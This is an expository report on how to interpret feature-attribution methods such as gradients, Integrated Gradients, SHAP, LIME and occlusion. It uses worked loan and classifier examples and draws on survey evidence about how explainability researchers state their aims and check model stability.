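# Interpreting feature attributions: purpose, model conditions, hyperparameters, and high, near-zero and negative scores

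## What an attribution is and what its authors should state

A feature attribution gives each input of a machine-learning model a number for how much that input mattered to one of the model's outputs. Researchers developed such methods because the most accurate models, such as deep neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, are often too complicated for even an expert to follow. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, illustrate the idea with a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. Sneezing and headache receive positive weights, and the absence of fatigue receives a negative one. A doctor can check these weights against medical knowledge before acting on the prediction.

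Different methods can give very different scores for the same model and input, even when none contains an error. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A reader therefore has to know what a method computes before interpreting its scores.

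### Terms

A model is a function f that takes inputs x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns one or more numbers. A feature is one input that receives its own score, such as a column of a table, a pixel, a region of an image, or a piece of a word. Attribution methods explain one number at a time, so the user of a model with many outputs has to choose which number to explain. This explained output could be the score for "flu" or the difference between two class scores. The attribution φᵢ is the number that a method assigns to feature i for that output.

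Measuring how much a feature mattered requires something to compare against. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution at input x only relative to a baseline, a reference input x′. They reason that when people blame a cause, they tacitly compare what happened with a case in which the cause was absent, and the baseline represents that absence. They suggest a black image for image models and a vector of zeros for text models. Some methods average the results over a set of reference inputs, called a background distribution.

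Many methods aim for completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

Sarpong and Commey regard completeness as the closest thing the field has to a universal target. It matters most where people use the score as a quantity, as with an insurance premium. But completeness fixes only the total, which can be divided among features in infinitely many ways.

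An attribution is local if it concerns one input, such as one loan applicant, and global if it summarises a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature can be important globally but unimportant for a given case, or the reverse. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) use the terms differently in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, with "local" for the response to infinitesimally small changes and "global" for an effect measured against a baseline. Both concern a single input, so both are local in the more common sense.

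### The methods

The **gradient** attribution φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x, is the rate at which the output changes as feature i changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied it to image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They argued that even a very nonlinear score is roughly linear close to a given image, and that the gradient gives the weights of that linear approximation. They took absolute values, so their maps show how strongly each pixel influences the score but not in which direction.

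**Gradient times input.** φᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. This is what feature i would contribute, counted from zero, if the slope at x held all the way. Ancona and colleagues show how far it can depart from the gradient with a linear forecast of capital from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so someone with new money should put it into the second investment. If the investor had placed 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, gradient times input gives 105,000 and 10,000, and the first investment accounts for most of the final 115,000. (The paper prints the second product as 1,000, evidently a slip, since the parts must add up to the total.)

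**Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues average the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiply it by the distance that the feature travelled:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The result is feature i's share of the total change along that line. In practice, the user approximates the integral by evaluating the gradient about 20 to 300 times.

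**Shapley values and SHAP.** The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players. They join one at a time, each receives credit for the change in output at the moment it joins, and the Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders of joining. The calculation needs a value function v(S), a rule for what the model outputs when only the features in the set S count as known:

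φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i. The simplest value function sets every unknown feature to its baseline value. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which instead uses the model's expected output given the known features. SHAP values therefore add up to the difference between the model's prediction for this input and its average prediction.

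**LIME.** Ribeiro and colleagues create many altered copies of the input, run the model on each, and fit a simple surrogate g, usually linear, to the results. They choose the g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered copy of the original input x, z′ records which features it keeps, and Ω penalises complicated surrogate models. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between x and z grows. Each attribution is a coefficient of the simple surrogate that best approximates the complex model near x. Lundberg and Lee proved that one particular choice of weights, with no penalty, makes these coefficients equal to Shapley values. LIME's weights are heuristic and do not guarantee this equality.

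**Occlusion** scores a feature by how much the model's output drops when that feature is set to its baseline value and the others are left unchanged: φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i set to its baseline value). Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. When the square hid a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball in the picture was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball".

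**Permutation importance** is the only global method in the list. The user shuffles the values of one feature among the rows of a dataset and measures how much worse the model performs. *A Bayesian joint model of multiple longitudinal and categorical outcomes* (2024), an application to the blood cancer multiple myeloma, writes the score as VI_p = M_p − M_base, where M_p and M_base are the model's error with and without shuffling feature p. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) defines nearly the same quantity, called "model reliance", as the change in loss when a new random draw replaces the feature. Retraining the model without the feature is a different method because, as *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) points out, it compares two models and so does not measure how much either relies on the feature.

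### A loan model small enough to check by hand

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula:

score = min(income, 2) − debt × (1 − guarantor)

Income raises the score up to a cap of 2 and has no effect beyond it. Debt lowers the score unless the loan has a guarantor (1 for yes, 0 for no). An applicant with income 3, debt 1 and a guarantor scores min(3, 2) − 1 × 0 = 2. An all-zero baseline scores 0, so a complete attribution has to add up to 2. All results below are in the order income, debt, guarantor.

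The gradient is (0, 0, 1). Income is past the cap, so small changes in it have no effect. The slope for debt is −(1 − guarantor), which is 0 here, and the slope for the guarantor equals the debt, which is 1. Gradient methods treat the guarantor as a continuous number, although an applicant either has one or doesn't. Multiplying the gradient by the inputs (3, 1, 1) also gives (0, 0, 1).

For Integrated Gradients, the inputs at a fraction α of the way from the baseline are (3α, α, α). The slope for income is 1 until 3α reaches 2, two thirds of the way along the path, and 0 after that. Its average is 2/3, which multiplied by the distance 3 gives 2. The slope for debt is −(1 − α), which averages −0.5, and the slope for the guarantor is α, which averages 0.5. The attributions are therefore (2, −0.5, 0.5). The kink at the cap does not affect the result because it is a single point on the path.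 *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that attributions for networks with such kinks match those for smooth approximations of the same network.

The Shapley calculation sets unknown features to zero and averages each feature's contribution over every order in which the features can be added. Income always adds 2. Debt subtracts 1 if it is added before the guarantor and changes nothing if added after, so it averages −0.5. The guarantor adds 0 if it comes before debt and 1 if after, so it averages 0.5. The attributions are again (2, −0.5, 0.5).

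Occlusion removes one feature at a time from the full application. Without income, the score falls from 2 to 0. Without the debt, it stays at 2, because the guarantor already cancels the debt's effect. Without the guarantor, it falls to 1. The drops in score give the attribution (2, 0, 1).

| Method | Income | Debt | Guarantor | Sum | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Which small change would move the score now? |
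| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | What would each feature contribute if the present slopes held from zero? |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | How does the gap of 2 divide up if all features grow together from zero? |
| Shapley values | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | How does the gap of 2 divide up if features arrive one by one, averaged over orders? |
| Occlusion to zero | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | What does the applicant lose if one item goes to zero? |

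Only Integrated Gradients and Shapley values add up to 2. The occlusion sum is too high because the guarantor's attribution includes cancelling the debt penalty, while the debt's attribution doesn't include the penalty itself. The gradient's sum is meaningless because its entries have different units (score per unit of income, score per unit of debt). A different baseline would change several of these rows.

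LIME has no single row because its result depends on how the user samples and weights the altered copies. The coefficients are (2, −0.5, 0.5) if "absent" means zero, the fit has no complexity penalty, and all eight combinations of present and absent features have equal weight. They approach the occlusion result, (2, 0, 1), if nearly all the weight is on the applicant and the three copies that each lack one feature. Permutation importance has no row either, because it needs a dataset. If every applicant in the dataset earns more than 2, shuffling incomes changes nobody's score, so income has zero global importance, even though Integrated Gradients gives this applicant's income the largest share.

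Sundararajan and colleagues would consider the gradient's zero score for income a mistake. They require that if input and baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs also differ, that feature must receive a non-zero score. Their counterexample, a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, has the same shape as the income term in the loan model. Ancona and colleagues are more permissive because they see gradients as serving a separate task, finding out how to change an input in order to change the output. Zero is the right answer for an applicant who asks whether a raise would help, but the wrong one for an applicant who asks whether their income helped compared with having none. Readers cannot tell from the score alone which question it answers.

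Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree in this example because the income term involves only one feature and both methods split the product of debt and guarantor evenly. They differ on min(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline and inputs 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives the whole change of 1 to x₁, which is the smaller input all along the path, whereas Shapley values give each feature a half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective". Each method comes with a theorem that it is the only one to satisfy certain axioms, but only within a stated class of methods. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for Integrated Gradients.

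Most of this disagreement would disappear on a linear model with a zero baseline, where Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and two related methods give identical results. They also show the disagreement in a real network by deleting pixels from an image of a handwritten zero in the order each method ranked them. Deleting pixels in occlusion's order lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 deletions the Integrated Gradients order had the larger effect. They interpret this to mean that occlusion better describes each feature in isolation and Integrated Gradients better describes many features together.

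### Six questions for the authors of a method

If a lender tells the applicant only that "income: 0" came out of an explanation tool, the applicant cannot work out what that means. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, an essay on explainable AI (XAI), think that the people who propose a method should supply the missing part. They complain that many papers offer formalism, attractive heatmaps and a home-made benchmark, and never name a purpose. They deliberately single out no papers, so the essay is weak evidence of how common the fault is, but the loan model shows why the demand is reasonable anyway. They want every new method to come with answers to six questions, which the loan model can make concrete:

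1. *What is the method for, and how should people apply it?* The gradient is for finding small changes that would move the output.
2. *Under what conditions on the model does it have a clear reading?* A gradient describes the model near one input. Beyond the income cap it carries no information about the slope below the cap.
3. *How do the hyperparameters, the settings that the user chooses, affect the reading?* For Integrated Gradients the main one is the baseline, and for LIME the width σ can move the debt coefficient between −0.5 and 0.
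4. *What do high, near-zero and negative values mean intuitively?* Debt scores 0 under occlusion because the guarantor is present, and the same debt would cost the applicant a full point without one.
5. *How does the explanation guide actions and decisions?* A zero gradient for income tells the applicant not to expect a better score from a small raise. It does not tell them that they could safely lose half their income, which would bring the score down to 1.5.
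6. *When is another method better, and why?* A lender who must account for the whole score of 2 needs a complete method, and occlusion is not one.

The essay addresses inventors of methods, but a user has to answer most of the same questions about a particular model and dataset. Sarpong and Commey turn similar demands into a reporting checklist for studies that apply attributions. The following sections take the questions in the order a user meets them: the purpose, the condition of the model and its data, the settings, the scores, and then the tests and wording that can support a decision. The report returns to the sixth question wherever a method's conditions fail.

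## Stating the purpose and the output being explained

A developer may want to know why a model fails, while an auditor may want to know whether it breaks a rule. A scientist may want to know what it has learned about the world, and a rejected applicant may want to know what to do next. Freiesleben and König argue that no single method, even with ideal settings, could serve all of these purposes. Each purpose raises its own question, which determines the number to explain and the method to use.

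### From a purpose to a question

"Why did the model reject this applicant?" is too vague to match to a method. These are more precise versions for a lender:

| Purpose | Question | What needs explaining | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Which inputs pulled down the score of a good applicant whom the model rejected? | The model's score, compared with a typical applicant's | Integrated Gradients or Shapley values |
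| Auditing | Does the model treat two groups of applicants differently? | The model's decisions across both groups | A fairness measure, with attributions to look for the cause |
| Learning about the world | Do people with more debt repay less often? | Actual repayment | An importance or effect estimate that has a proven link to the data |
| Advising the applicant | What could this person change to get the loan? | The decision | A counterfactual limited to things the person can change |
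| Contesting the decision | Would the model have approved the same person at another age? | The decision | A counterfactual that may include age |

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different outcome. Freiesleben and König use age to show how two purposes can conflict even when both call for a counterfactual. A counterfactual meant as advice should leave out age, because nobody can become younger. But age discrimination may be a good reason to contest a decision, so a counterfactual for that purpose must be able to include age.

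Attributions can mislead someone who needs advice. Suppose the lender in the loan model approves scores of 1 or more, and an applicant has income 1, debt 1 and no guarantor, for a score of 1 − 1 = 0. With an all-zero baseline, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and occlusion all attribute 1 to income, −1 to debt and 0 to the guarantor. The guarantor gets 0 because the applicant and the baseline both lack one. But finding a guarantor would raise the score to 1 and secure the loan, as would paying off the debt or raising income to 2. A search for counterfactuals would find all three options.

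Some purposes are too broad for any method. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, doubt that a single statistic could capture "trust" or "understanding", and want papers to name the specific questions a method can answer. They also advise against using an explanation to infer a property that people can measure directly. The auditor in the table therefore starts with a fairness measure.

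Practical limits narrow the choice further. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) lists the scope of an explanation, the aspect of the model it concerns, the access to the model it requires, and its cost. For example, an outside auditor who can only submit applications and read the scores cannot compute exact gradients, even if they would suit the question well.

### The model and the world

In philosophy, the explanandum is what needs explaining, and the explanans is what explains it. Freiesleben and König think much confusion in the field comes from leaving the explanandum unclear. The explanandum can be the model's prediction, the real target that the model is trained to predict, or an element inside the model, such as the activity of one unit in a network. The explanans can be the model's inputs, the real circumstances that those inputs record, the training data, or an internal element.

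"The score was low because the income field contained a 1" explains a model's prediction in terms of its input, whereas "This person will probably default because they earn little" explains a real outcome in terms of the person's circumstances. The first statement can be true while the second is false, for example if the model is bad at predicting defaults.

The question "which features matter?" can have different answers for the model and for the world. Suppose a model uses only the income that applicants declare, but the dataset also contains income from tax records, and the two always match. The tax-record income is irrelevant to the model, since changing it never changes a prediction, but it predicts repayment exactly as well as declared income does.

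Shapley values can reflect either view, depending on the value function. Suppose the model's output equals declared income, and an applicant's declared income and tax-record income are both 1 unit above their average. If the value function fills in unknown features independently of the known ones, declared income gets 1 and the tax record gets 0. If it uses the expected output given the known features, each gets 0.5, because either income determines the other. Sarpong and Commey point out that these two value functions agree in general only when the features are independent.

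*Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) states that a positive weight in an explanation of a model implies only that the feature is useful to that model. Another equally accurate model might use a different feature instead. A feature can also help a model without being associated with the target itself, and statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

Scientists usually care about the world. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, complain that research on explanations often conflates auditing a model with learning about the phenomenon it represents. Their example is a researcher who wants to know how language skills and maths skills are related, and who has data on students in Portuguese schools. She first fits a linear model:

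predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − average Portuguese grade)

Grades run from 0 to 20. The slope means that students who score one point higher in Portuguese tend to score about 0.77 points higher in maths, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. She then trains a neural network on all the available features, and the mean squared error on the test set drops from 16.0 to 8.9. (Some of that gain may come from the extra features rather than the network.) But none of the network's weights corresponds to anything about students. A large weight can raise the predicted grade, lower it or make no difference, depending on all the other weights.

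Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that the researcher should start with a question about students, such as what maths grade to expect for a given Portuguese grade, and then work out how to answer it from the predictions of the whole network. They favour methods that query the model with realistic combinations of features, and they add an estimate of the uncertainty. Without further assumptions, the answer is only about associations, so a school cannot use it to determine whether extra Portuguese lessons would improve maths grades. Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading attributions as causal effects, which they consider a major source of misinterpretation where the stakes are high.

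Attribution methods differ in how much scientists can learn from them. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed importance methods in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* and found that these methods provide insight into the process behind the data only under certain conditions. Because results from different methods have different interpretations, they think choosing the right method still requires expert knowledge.

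### How often researchers define their aims

In *Position* (ICML 2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether researchers define what their explanations are for. They collected 617 explainability papers from recent editions of three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper's claims. By this count, 77% of the papers propose a new method as their main contribution, while only 11% formally define explainability.

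To check the language model, Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 22 (88%). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between about 70% and 96%. The checks also average barely more than one answer for each of the 20 questions. The 77% would remain a majority even after a good deal of error. The 11% is much less secure, because with an error rate of 12% on that question, the whole figure could be error or the true share could be twice as large.

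The 11% figure comes from asking a language model whether each paper gave a formal mathematical definition, so a paper that explained in plain words who should use its method and why would still count as a "no". In the same survey, 76% of the papers claimed to show some concrete benefit, such as debugging a model or finding a spurious correlation. Most researchers evidently have a use in mind, but they rarely define the aim precisely enough for someone else to check whether a method achieves it.

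Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners and based their main results on the 34 who had applied explanation methods to existing models. About 71% of these 34 worked in academia. Respondents could choose several goals, and the most common were understanding patterns in data (58.8%), increasing trust (58.8%) and debugging (52.9%). Some said it was unclear how to set a method's parameters (26.5%), while others had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users (44.1%) or did not know how to check the quality of an explanation (44.1%). More people had picked their method because it was easy to use (52.9%) or popular (47.1%) than because rigorous research supported it (29.4%).

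The 26.5% represents only nine respondents and the 44.1% only fifteen. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. The survey is good evidence that some people with experience of the methods have these difficulties, but it doesn't reliably measure how common the difficulties are in industry.

Larger reviews suggest that researchers often leave explanations untested and rarely run user studies. Mainali and Weber (2023), in *What's meant by explainable model*, examined 187 papers from 2016 to 2022 that applied a model to a practical problem and called it explainable. In 152 of them (81%), the researchers did not evaluate the explanation method in any way. The sample included only open-access papers, and one person did the manual review. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025)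 started from more than 18,000 papers and reports that only 0.7% of those claiming to make models explainable to humans had tested this with people. Moshkovitz and colleagues found a much higher share of user studies, 11%, but they looked only at three selective conferences and counted what papers claimed.

Freiesleben and König argue that a method's purpose determines how researchers should evaluate it, so a method for debugging should help developers find bugs, and a method for estimating a property of the data should recover that property in a simulation. Without a purpose, researchers can judge an explanation only by whether it looks right.

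### Can useful methods come before definitions?

Bordt and colleagues think many explanation methods have a deeper problem than poor documentation. They describe an explanation as a statistic of a function. An attribution reduces a complicated model to a short list of numbers, just as an average reduces a dataset to one number. In their sense, a statistic has an interpretation if it formalises an intuitive concept and its relationship to that concept is clear. Counterfactuals have an interpretation because they formalise the question "What would need to change to get a different prediction?"

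Bordt and colleagues argue that feature attributions lack an agreed meaning. All attribution methods are meant to show which features are important, yet they disagree, as they did on the loan model, so they cannot all formalise the same concept. Bordt and colleagues contrast this with computability, where several independent definitions turned out to be equivalent, which convinced mathematicians that they had captured the intuitive idea. They expect people to misread attributions, since scientists often misinterpret even p-values, which do have an agreed meaning.

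The argument undermines "importance" as a single concept, but it does not show that every individual attribution is meaningless. Occlusion, for example, still shows how much the score would drop if one item were set to zero. A user can avoid much of the problem by reporting that drop without calling the item "important". Shapley values are harder to report this way, because few people would naturally ask for an average over all the orders in which features could be added.

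Some researchers would object that definitions shouldn't have to come first, and Moshkovitz and colleagues set out several versions of this objection. One is that new methods can produce insights that practitioners can use immediately, while foundational work may take years. Another is that existing methods may be so flawed that building theory around them would be a waste. A third is that deep learning had working architectures long before any theory of why they worked, so explanation methods might develop in the same way.

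Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that progress in deep learning was clear because anyone could see whether a new architecture predicted better on a shared benchmark. Explanation research has no such signal, so they expect more ad hoc methods to add to the confusion. They use "foundations" to mean clear goals and evaluations, which need not be theorems about today's methods. They don't ask researchers to stop developing methods.

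The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues gives the other side some support. Of the 34 respondents, 44.1% said that explanations had helped them significantly and another 32.4% said moderately, even though many could not check the quality of the explanations they used. But these are self-reports, and the paper cites earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations that they misunderstood. The reply is convincing for methods that promise "explainability" in general, but weaker for a narrow task such as finding a bug deliberately planted in a model. Success at such a task is easy to measure, so trial and error could work as it did in deep learning, although someone would still have to choose the task first.

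### Score, probability or contrast

Even with a clear purpose, the user of a classifier has to decide which output to explain. A typical classifier computes a score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. For two classes, the probability of A is

p(A) = e^A / (e^A + e^B)

Suppose the scores for classes A and B are 2x and 3x, and x goes from a baseline of 0 to 1. A's score rises from 0 to 2, but B's rises from 0 to 3, so A's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.27. Because x is the only feature, any complete method must attribute the whole change in the output to it. The attribution is therefore +2 for A's score and −0.23 for A's probability. Both are correct, but the +2 does not mean that x made A more likely.

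Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, identify another problem with scores. Two networks that make identical predictions can have very different score attributions, because adding the same amount to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even if that amount depends on the input. In the example, subtracting 3x from both scores gives A = −x and B = 0. The probabilities stay the same for every x, but the attribution for A's score changes from +2 to −1.

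*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an image classifier with Grad-CAM, a method that turns gradients at a late layer into a heatmap. The researchers added the same term to every class score, and made that term depend strongly on units at one corner of the layer. The probabilities and the heatmaps based on them did not change, but the heatmaps based on scores, which should have located a soccer ball, became badly distorted.

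Probabilities have a weakness of their own. The gradient of a class probability is

∂p(A)/∂x = p(A) × [∂A/∂x − Σₖ p(k) ∂k/∂x]

where the sum runs over all classes k, including A. When p(A) is close to 1, the sum is almost equal to ∂A/∂x, and the gradient nearly vanishes even for features that the prediction depends on. Lerma and Lucas therefore recommend probabilities in general but allow scores for methods that use the gradient at a single point, such as Grad-CAM. Integrated Gradients suffers less because it does not depend on one point. They also tried the logarithm of the probability, which in most cases gave maps that looked much the same as those for the probability itself.

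Researchers differ on which output to explain. Sarpong and Commey define a classifier's output as the score before softmax, while Lerma and Lucas maintain that Integrated Gradients should use only probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) observes that attribution methods generally don't clearly distinguish between the two. In its tests on three datasets, the methods performed consistently whichever output they explained. The choice may therefore matter less on many real images than in the worked example, but a reader can't know this in advance for a particular prediction.

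A third option is to explain the difference between two class scores. This answers "why A rather than B?", where A is the fact and B the foil. In the example, A − B = −x, so x gets −1, made up of +2 from A's score and −3 from B's. Anything added to both scores cancels out, which removes the ambiguity that Lerma and Lucas found. The difference also doesn't flatten just because the probability is close to 1.

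Explaining a probability already involves contrasts of this kind. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves for Grad-CAM, before the step that removes negative values, that the heatmap for a class probability is a weighted sum of the differences between that class's score heatmap and those of all the other classes:

E_prob(A) = p(A) × Σₖ p(k) × [E_score(A) − E_score(k)]

Here the sum runs over the classes other than A. At x = 0 in the example, the same formula applied to gradients gives 0.5 × 0.5 × (2 − 3) = −0.25, which is the slope of A's probability at that point. More probable classes have more weight in the sum, and a class with almost no probability has very little. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) describes explanations of the probability in the same way, and notes that researchers were computing them long before anyone proved they were contrastive.

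With more than two classes, the user also has to choose the foil. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) considers several ways to combine all the rivals into one, including their average score, their highest score and a smooth version of the maximum called log-sum-exp. The choice can reverse the sign of an attribution. Add a third class C to the example, with a score that is always 0:

| Explained output | At x = 0 | At x = 1 | Attribution of x |
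|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Probability of A | 0.33 | 0.26 | −0.07 |
| A − B | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| A − C | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| A − average of B and C | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| A − higher of B and C | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| A − log(e^B + e^C) | −0.69 | −1.05 | −0.36 |

The feature x favours B over A and A over C. Averaging the rivals hides that B has overtaken A. The log-sum-exp version equals the log-odds of A against all other classes combined, so it always moves in the same direction as A's probability.

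The purpose of an explanation usually suggests a foil, which is an alternative output to compare with the model's actual output. A developer investigating a misclassified image, for example, would compare the class the model chose with the correct one. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) uses a single foil in this way and keeps only the part of a network's internal representation that distinguishes the foil from the model's actual output.

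*Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) shows how much a contrast can change the interpretation of attributions in a real image classifier. Visser and colleagues broke down the network's internal activity for each class into ten visual patterns, or "concepts", and applied Integrated Gradients to the difference between two class scores. The attributions were therefore assigned to internal elements instead of pixels. In the comparison of beagles with English foxhounds, which the network often confuses, one beagle concept had a strongly negative attribution, meaning that it favoured the foxhound. Another concept was important for recognising beagles but much less important for separating the two breeds. Several concepts raised both scores, and their effects largely cancelled out, as general evidence of a hound would. In the comparison of beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks,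 which the network confuses less often, more of the same concepts clearly favoured the beagle.

Visser and colleagues also tested the rankings by removing concepts from the network's activity across 202 pairs of classes. Removing the two highest-ranked concepts changed the difference between the class scores more than removing two random ones did. The contrastive ranking's advantage over a non-contrastive one was clearest for concepts that favoured the foil. They place more confidence in the order and signs of the attributions than in their size, because the ten concepts reproduce the network's activity only approximately.

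## Checking the model's accuracy, stability and local shape

An attribution method returns scores for any model it can run on, including one that has learned nothing useful. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) describes a gradient-boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees, trained on 20 features of pure noise. The target was unrelated to the features, so the best possible model was a constant. With little training data, the model learned accidental patterns, and SHAP gave non-zero scores to the features the model had used. Permutation importance on new data showed that none of the 20 features helped the model predict the target.

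Both results are correct. The model relied on those features, and they did not help it predict anything. But someone who saw only the SHAP scores might conclude that the features affect the target.

### Accuracy on held-out data

You can catch this failure by comparing the model's error on the training data with its error on held-out data, which played no part in training. Molnar and colleagues show the typical patterns with a simulated target, Y = X₁² + X₂ − 5X₁X₂ + noise. A linear regression had a high error on both sets because it cannot represent the curve or the interaction. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had a low error on the training data and a much higher one on the held-out data, a sign of overfitting. A support vector machine had low errors on both. In plots of the average prediction against each feature, only the support vector machine came close to the true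 curves.

A model's error also needs to be compared with that of a trivial guess. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) predicted whether medical shipments travelled by air or by truck and ship. Always guessing "air" is right 75.8% of the time. Their weakest trained model reached 83.3% accuracy, which removes less than a third of the errors from always guessing "air". Their best reached 86.8%, which removes less than half.

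No error threshold separates good models from bad ones, because nobody knows the lowest error that the data allow. A model with a low average error can also be far off on the case being explained. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) studied a set of models that all predicted house prices about equally well. One house cost 466,000 dollars, but every model predicted between 350,000 and 415,000. Attributions for that house therefore explain a prediction that is at least 51,000 dollars too low.

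Attributions of an inaccurate model can still help a developer debug it or an applicant contest its decision, but they do not support claims about the world, such as "people with more debt repay less often".

### Equally accurate models with different attributions

Suppose the feature x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁, like the declared and tax-record incomes earlier, and the target equals x₁. These three models then predict perfectly, but their attributions at x₁ = x₂ = 1 with a zero baseline differ:

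| Model | Prediction at (1, 1) | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Prediction at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3x₁ − 2x₂ | 1 | 3 | −2 | 3 |

The models are linear, so gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and baseline Shapley values all give these scores. Any model of the form a × x₁ + (1 − a) × x₂ would predict equally well, with attributions a and 1 − a. The models also make the same predictions on held-out data from the same source, because x₂ is a copy of x₁ there too.

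The scores accurately describe three different models. The last column shows what happens if the copy breaks, for example because the tax-record feed fails and sends a zero. But the −2 does not mean that people with a higher tax-record income are worse borrowers. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) proved in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* that models that agree only on realistic inputs are guaranteed equal scores if the value function fills in missing features from the known ones. The next section examines this choice of value function.

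Researchers call a set of models with nearly the lowest achievable error a Rashomon set. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, gives a short proof that no single ranking can order two features correctly for every model in such a set if the models differ in which feature they rely on more. For example, if one model relies more on income than on debt and another relies more on debt, a single ranking that puts either feature first is wrong about one of the models. The ranking must either change with the model or leave the two features unordered.

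### How much attributions vary in practice

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) tested which source of chance in training most changes a neural network's top-ranked features. They trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their initial weights, only in the order of the training examples, or only in dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. For pairs of similarly accurate networks that predicted the same class for an input, they measured how many top-ranked features the two shared. On three tabular datasets, changing the initial weights generally reduced this overlap most. On two image datasets, the three sources differed less in their effect, but the image networks also had a different architecture, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture.

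Fixing the random seed makes a result reproducible, but it only hides this variation. The number of near-optimal models also doesn't show how much their attributions vary. On the tabular data, changing the order of the examples usually produced more near-optimal networks than changing the initial weights, but the attributions of those networks agreed more.

Balfaqih and Arief retrained their freight models 20 times and compared each run's list of the five features with the highest average SHAP magnitude. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for the random forest, so two lists typically shared four or five features. It averaged 0.38 for a small neural network, or two to three shared features. Each run also drew a new training set, so some of the variation comes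 from the data.

Which model has the most stable feature ranking depends on the measure of stability. Over all 47 features, logistic regression was the most stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.92. The tree models had 0.76 to 0.79 because their many unimportant features kept changing places. For a reader who cares about the main reasons for a prediction, the stability of the top-ranked features is more relevant.

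Some feature rankings change little across random seeds. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026), SHAP rankings from elite football data had an average correlation between seeds of 0.99 for a random forest and 0.91 for a neural network.

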